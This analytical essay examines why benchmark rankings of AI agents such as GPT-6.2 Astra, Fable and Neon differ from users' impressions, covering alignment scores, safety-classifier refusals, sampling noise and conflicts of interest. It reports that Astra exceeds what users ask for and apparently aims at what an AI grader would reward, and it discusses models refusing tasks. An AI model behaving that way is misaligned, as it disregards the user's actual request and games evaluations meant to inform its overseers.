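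The results by field raise another doubt about Astra's first place. In posts that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, SemiAnalysis gives Astra 37.6% in alignment, four times the previous best, Fable 5.2's 9.3%. If the eleven fields count equally, alignment contributes 2.6 points of Astra's 2.9-point lead over Fable. Over the other ten, Astra averages about 17.5% and Fable about 17.1%. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which Astra asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. That is good behaviour, but it isn't evidence that Astra is better than Fable at chip design or trading.

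Astra's lead over Neon is more solid, and it is also the result that most directly contradicts the social media verdict. Even if Neon scored zero in alignment, that field would account for only 3.4 points of the 9.2-point lead. The remaining lead would fall just short of statistical significance by the method above, so it is fairly good evidence that Astra can solve more of these hard problems.

### Pleasant or capable?

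Kan and colleagues think the disagreement arises because most people who post about new models don't work on problems hard enough to test the models' limits, so their verdicts reflect "how pleasant models are to work with". They agree with the users that OpenAI's newest models are extremely unpleasant. They blame the training, which they think relied very heavily on reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for successful results) and had poor example answers for the model to imitate. They offer no evidence for that diagnosis.

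The first half of the argument is that when a user's ordinary tasks are saturated, meaning all three models complete them, the user will choose by tone, speed or price. A harder test could then rank the models in a completely different order without anyone having made a mistake.

It's a reasonable explanation, but SemiAnalysis is an interested party because GDPx is its own product. Earlier in the year it had also predicted the decline of Google's Gemini models, and Kan and colleagues now admit that forecast was wrong. The firm's attitude to informal judgement has varied too. In April, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) compared coding agents through hands-on use in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, and promised in the subtitle to explain why benchmarks are bad. When GDPx came out, Kan and colleagues were "pleasantly surprised" by how well one of its rankings matched their own impressions. That agreement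 only weakly supports the benchmark, since the same people formed the impressions and designed the test.

### The case for the practitioners

Many of the people who post about agents are programmers, and their impressions may match the benchmark's results for programming. The headline summary of Kan and colleagues' results describes Astra as bad at software engineering, which is only one of GDPx's eleven fields. Google's Carbon narrowly won that field at the launch in early November. A programmer who preferred Gemini to an OpenAI model could therefore have been right about programming, even though the OpenAI model ranked higher overall.

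The users' complaints also concern one part of agentic capability, working out what the user wants. Mowshowitz, a blogger who collects reactions to each major release, considers Astra very intelligent but finds that it struggles with this. Users report that it takes on more than they asked for, and Mowshowitz suspects that it aims at whatever an AI grader would reward. A benchmark task usually specifies clearly what the agent has to deliver, so this weakness may lower benchmark scores only slightly.

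Misunderstood requests could change which agent ranks higher, as an invented example shows. Suppose agent A misunderstands 25% of ordinary requests and completes 90% of the ones it understands, while agent B misunderstands 5% and completes 80% of the rest. Then A finishes 0.75 × 90% = 67.5% of its jobs and B finishes 0.95 × 80% = 76%. A would score 10 points higher on a benchmark with perfectly clear instructions, but B is the better agent for a user who writes ordinary requests. Careful instructions would narrow B's lead, and Mowshowitz finds Astra highly useful for people who know how to set up the work.

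The rankings on Arena's agent board also fit the users' impressions, with Neon third and GPT-6.2 Astra thirteenth in early December. Voters there don't know which model they are judging, so company loyalty or social media fashion can't easily explain the gap, though a difference in how pleasant the models are to talk to could.

Astra has a record alignment score on GDPx, but Mowshowitz calls the model "pretty misaligned". The score and the comment may reflect different behaviour. An agent can ask for permission before it accesses a patient's records and still rewrite half of a program when the user asked for one small fix. Astra's lead over Fable in the overall ranking comes largely from its alignment score, so the choice of alignment tasks is especially important.

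### How refusals change the order

The strongest models come with safety classifiers, filters that block or divert answers on sensitive subjects such as computer attacks and dangerous biology. A blocked task looks like a failure even if the model could have done it. Kan and colleagues say that classifiers sometimes interfere in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. With all fields weighted equally, a model able to score 15% in both cybersecurity and biology would lose 2.7 points from its overall score if its classifier blocked every task in those fields. That is nearly as much as Astra's lead over Fable 5.2.

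SemiAnalysis therefore publishes a second leaderboard without these three fields. At launch, Meta's Muse Wonder Full led Claude Fable 5.1 on the main leaderboard, 9.0% to 8.5%. Kan and colleagues describe Meta's models as meaningfully behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's on the second leaderboard, so Meta's small lead probably depended on the fields with refusals. They also found that Muse Wonder Full was the best available model for cybersecurity "by a meaningful margin". A security team would have good reason to prefer it, regardless of what the other models could do without their filters.

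The late November version is harder to interpret because it both drops the three fields and gives partial credit in finance and law. Kan and colleagues put OpenAI first on both versions, but other models may have changed rank because of the new grading. Dropping whole fields is also a blunt method, because it removes tasks that no classifier blocked, along with the alignment tasks on which Astra did so well.

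Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker classifiers than GPT-6 Astra, but that the new model itself refuses tasks that the old classifiers blocked. They think Neon is the best model in biology mainly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuse more often.

Artificial Analysis instead has a second model finish what the first one refuses in some of its results. It labelled its September result for Fable 5.1 "max with fallback", and its more recent listings mark several Claude models in a similar way. It also uses a fallback in its Terminal-Bench runs, but its Coding Agent Index counts refusals as zero.

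Suppose a model passes a share *p* of the tasks it is allowed to attempt, its classifier blocks a share *b* of all tasks, and the fallback model passes a share *f* of the blocked ones. With *p* = 60%, *b* = 10% and *f* = 40%, the score depends on the rule as follows:

| Rule for blocked tasks | Formula | Score (%) | Against a rival that scores 57% without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | (1 − *b*)*p* | 54 | Behind |
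| Let another model take over | (1 − *b*)*p* + *bf* | 58 | Ahead |
| Leave them out | *p* | 60 | Ahead |

The rival is assumed to do equally well on blocked and unblocked tasks. Counting refusals as failures makes sense for a customer who needs the blocked kind of work and has no other model to use. The fallback score describes what customers get if the product switches models in the same way. Leaving out the blocked tasks comes closest to comparing the models' abilities, though only on permitted work. Kan and colleagues accept that either of their two leaderboards could be called correct.

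### How careful commentators reach a verdict

Some practitioners do much more than try a few prompts. Mowshowitz's reviews present the developer's claims alongside independent benchmarks and quoted reactions from named users, so readers can see who disagrees. Mowshowitz found that most reactions to Astra were negative, with a minority in favour. However, people who post their reactions are not a random sample of users, and one blogger notices only some of them.

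The resulting advice depends on the task, so a single ranking of models could not express it. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks and expects no appreciable gain over Opus 5.5 for most other purposes. For editing, Mowshowitz prefers Opus 5.5 at its maximum setting.

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, gives new models long, ambitious assignments. According to Mowshowitz, Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to do the most impressive thing it could, and then to hack some hardware, start a profitable business, reconstruct a famously hard humanities course and carry out original academic research. Mollick called the result "almost" artificial general intelligence, or "jagged" intelligence, which is excellent at some things and poor at others. Such assignments avoid the problem of easy tasks and can reveal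 abilities that no benchmark covers. They can't rank Fable against Astra unless Astra gets the same assignments, preferably more than once, and somebody compares the results without knowing which model produced them.

*I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* (Jozefiak, 2026) compares the September models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Jozefiak runs a personal agent built on Anthropic's models and says at the start that he or she likes Claude, but places Astra "a level above". That preference makes the praise for Astra more convincing than it would be from an OpenAI enthusiast. Jozefiak judged the models by how often they needed correcting before their output was usable, and ran no benchmark.

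That is a sensible measure of an agent, and anyone could turn it into a proper test by counting the corrections each model needs on the same tasks. Without a count, practitioners have to rely on memory, and one infuriating session can outweigh ten smooth ones.

Two impressions in the notes proved at least partly wrong when checked. Jozefiak had found Fable 5.1 "talky". People who had measured its writing reported that it was less wordy than Fable 5, but several others found that it used 25% to 50% more tokens on the same jobs because it took more initiative. Jozefiak had noticed a real change but mistaken it for wordiness. A belief that OpenAI's plans had no five-hour usage limit was also wrong for Codex, the product Jozefiak used.

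Usage limits also influenced the verdict. Anthropic capped Fable at half of the weekly allowance on its Max subscription, and Jozefiak felt this constantly, while Astra did similar jobs with fewer tokens. This matters to customers, but it reflects the subscription terms and running costs more than what the model can do.

### Where impressions go wrong

Most people try a new model on only a few tasks. Suppose one model passes 80% of a user's tasks and another passes 70%, which is a large difference by the standards of this field. If the user gives each model five tasks, the better model will pass more of them 50% of the time, the two will tie 27% of the time, and the worse model will pass more 23% of the time.

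The tasks are also often too easy. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, continues a well-known informal test that asks each model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. In one comparison of four OpenAI models, all twelve drawings had a recognisable pelican and bicycle, and they differed most clearly in the feathers and in how convincingly the bird steered and pedalled. Such drawings are very weak evidence of whether an agent can finish a day's work.

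In *Gemini 4 Neon is a great model*, Copes (2026) first tried Neon on two small tasks, rewriting a description of a code change and searching a long text. Neon got everything right. A perfect score on two small tasks cannot show how close Neon is to Opus 5.5 on difficult work, and Copes looked for better data from people who had tested Neon on harder tasks.

People can mistake a model's speed for ability. *Gemini 4 Neon shows how speed skews arena scores* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Neon produced 127 tokens a second, against 46 for Carbon. In the same analysis, a blogger called micjm modelled votes on a leaderboard called Agent Duel and found that speed influenced them almost as much as capability did, largely because people often vote before the answers are finished. The statistical model predicted nearly equal ratings for Neon (1,066) and Opus 5.5 (1,078). The size of the effect is uncertain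 because this is one model of one leaderboard, but if it is roughly right, part of the enthusiasm for Neon was for its speed. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) also advertised it as cheaper, and a user could rationally prefer a fast, cheap model that is slightly less capable.

Habit usually favours the model someone already uses. Over months, people learn how to phrase requests for it and build software around its quirks, so a new model has to work with instructions written for another one. Mowshowitz sticks with Opus 5.5 for most things partly to avoid thinking about the choice. But people sometimes have good reason to keep an older model. Jozefiak doubted the developers who had gone back from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, then tested both and found the older model better for some work.

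Early access adds a selection problem because developers choose who may test a model before its release and which comments to publish on launch day. In its launch material for Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported that testers found the model clearer than earlier versions. It also included several rounds of testimonials, which Mowshowitz thinks an AI wrote. Even if every quoted tester was sincere, readers saw only the comments the company selected. Testers who hope to be invited to test the next release also have a reason to comment favourably.

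Commercial ties are common, though the ones here look fairly harmless. Copes's site advertises a payments company and a maker of tools for voice and video agents, and it sells an AI workshop. Willison's blog had a sponsor promoting a tool for coding agents. None of these businesses depends on Google beating OpenAI, but they all gain from interest in AI agents, so the ties could make the whole field sound too good without changing the order of the models.

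GDPx may also have a conflict of interest. Kan and colleagues attribute much of the recent improvement on specialised benchmarks to startups that build training environments for AI. If any of GDPx's partners also sells such environments to a developer, that developer's models may have been trained on tasks similar to GDPx's, which would be hard for an outsider to detect.

Finally, reviewers copy one another. Copes's favourable second article relies largely on published scores and on tests by another developer, Theo, and O'Shei's note passes on micjm's analysis. Someone who reads all of these could easily mistake a few original tests for a broad consensus. If *n* opinions are equally noisy and every pair has a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as informative as

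$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.3, twenty reviewers are worth about three independent ones, and no number of reviewers is worth more than 3.3. A wave of praise for Neon is therefore much weaker evidence than the number of posts suggests.

### Statements against interest

Some impressions deserve more weight because the speaker had a reason to say the opposite. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer of the Grok models, said on November 10, 2026 that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK. Musk could know how Grok 4.8 performed before outsiders did, and he had a commercial reason to praise it.

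Musk's admission is good evidence about that one pair of models, although he gave no measurements and may have wanted to lower expectations before the release. It also fits the GDPx results for the previous version. In early November SemiAnalysis listed Grok 4.7 at 3.9% and Opus 5.5 at 12.0%, a gap too large to be chance. In the same statement Musk predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. That forecast deserves much less trust than the admission because it served the company's interests.

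OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a smaller concession when Astra came out. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman called the new models very smart but wrote that OpenAI had "more work ahead" on making them nice to work with. Together with SemiAnalysis's own complaints, this leaves little doubt that the users had noticed a real fault. Altman's praise for the models' intelligence adds no evidence, since any developer would say the same at a launch. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for a customer's hardest projects, but there is better evidence of its ability on hard problems from outside the company. For example, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Astra second.

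### Feeling faster and being faster

People can also misjudge how an AI tool affects their own work. In a trial METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But they took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

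The slowdown finding is out of date. METR ran a follow-up with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and newly recruited developers took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered these estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

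METR's 2025 trial still shows that skilled people can misjudge whether AI sped up or slowed down work they have just done, but the developers in it did not rank models. Developers who overestimate every model's benefit by the same amount can still rank the models correctly. Their ranking would be wrong if some models create a stronger illusion of progress than others, for example by answering quickly or sounding confident. The trial did not measure whether that happens.
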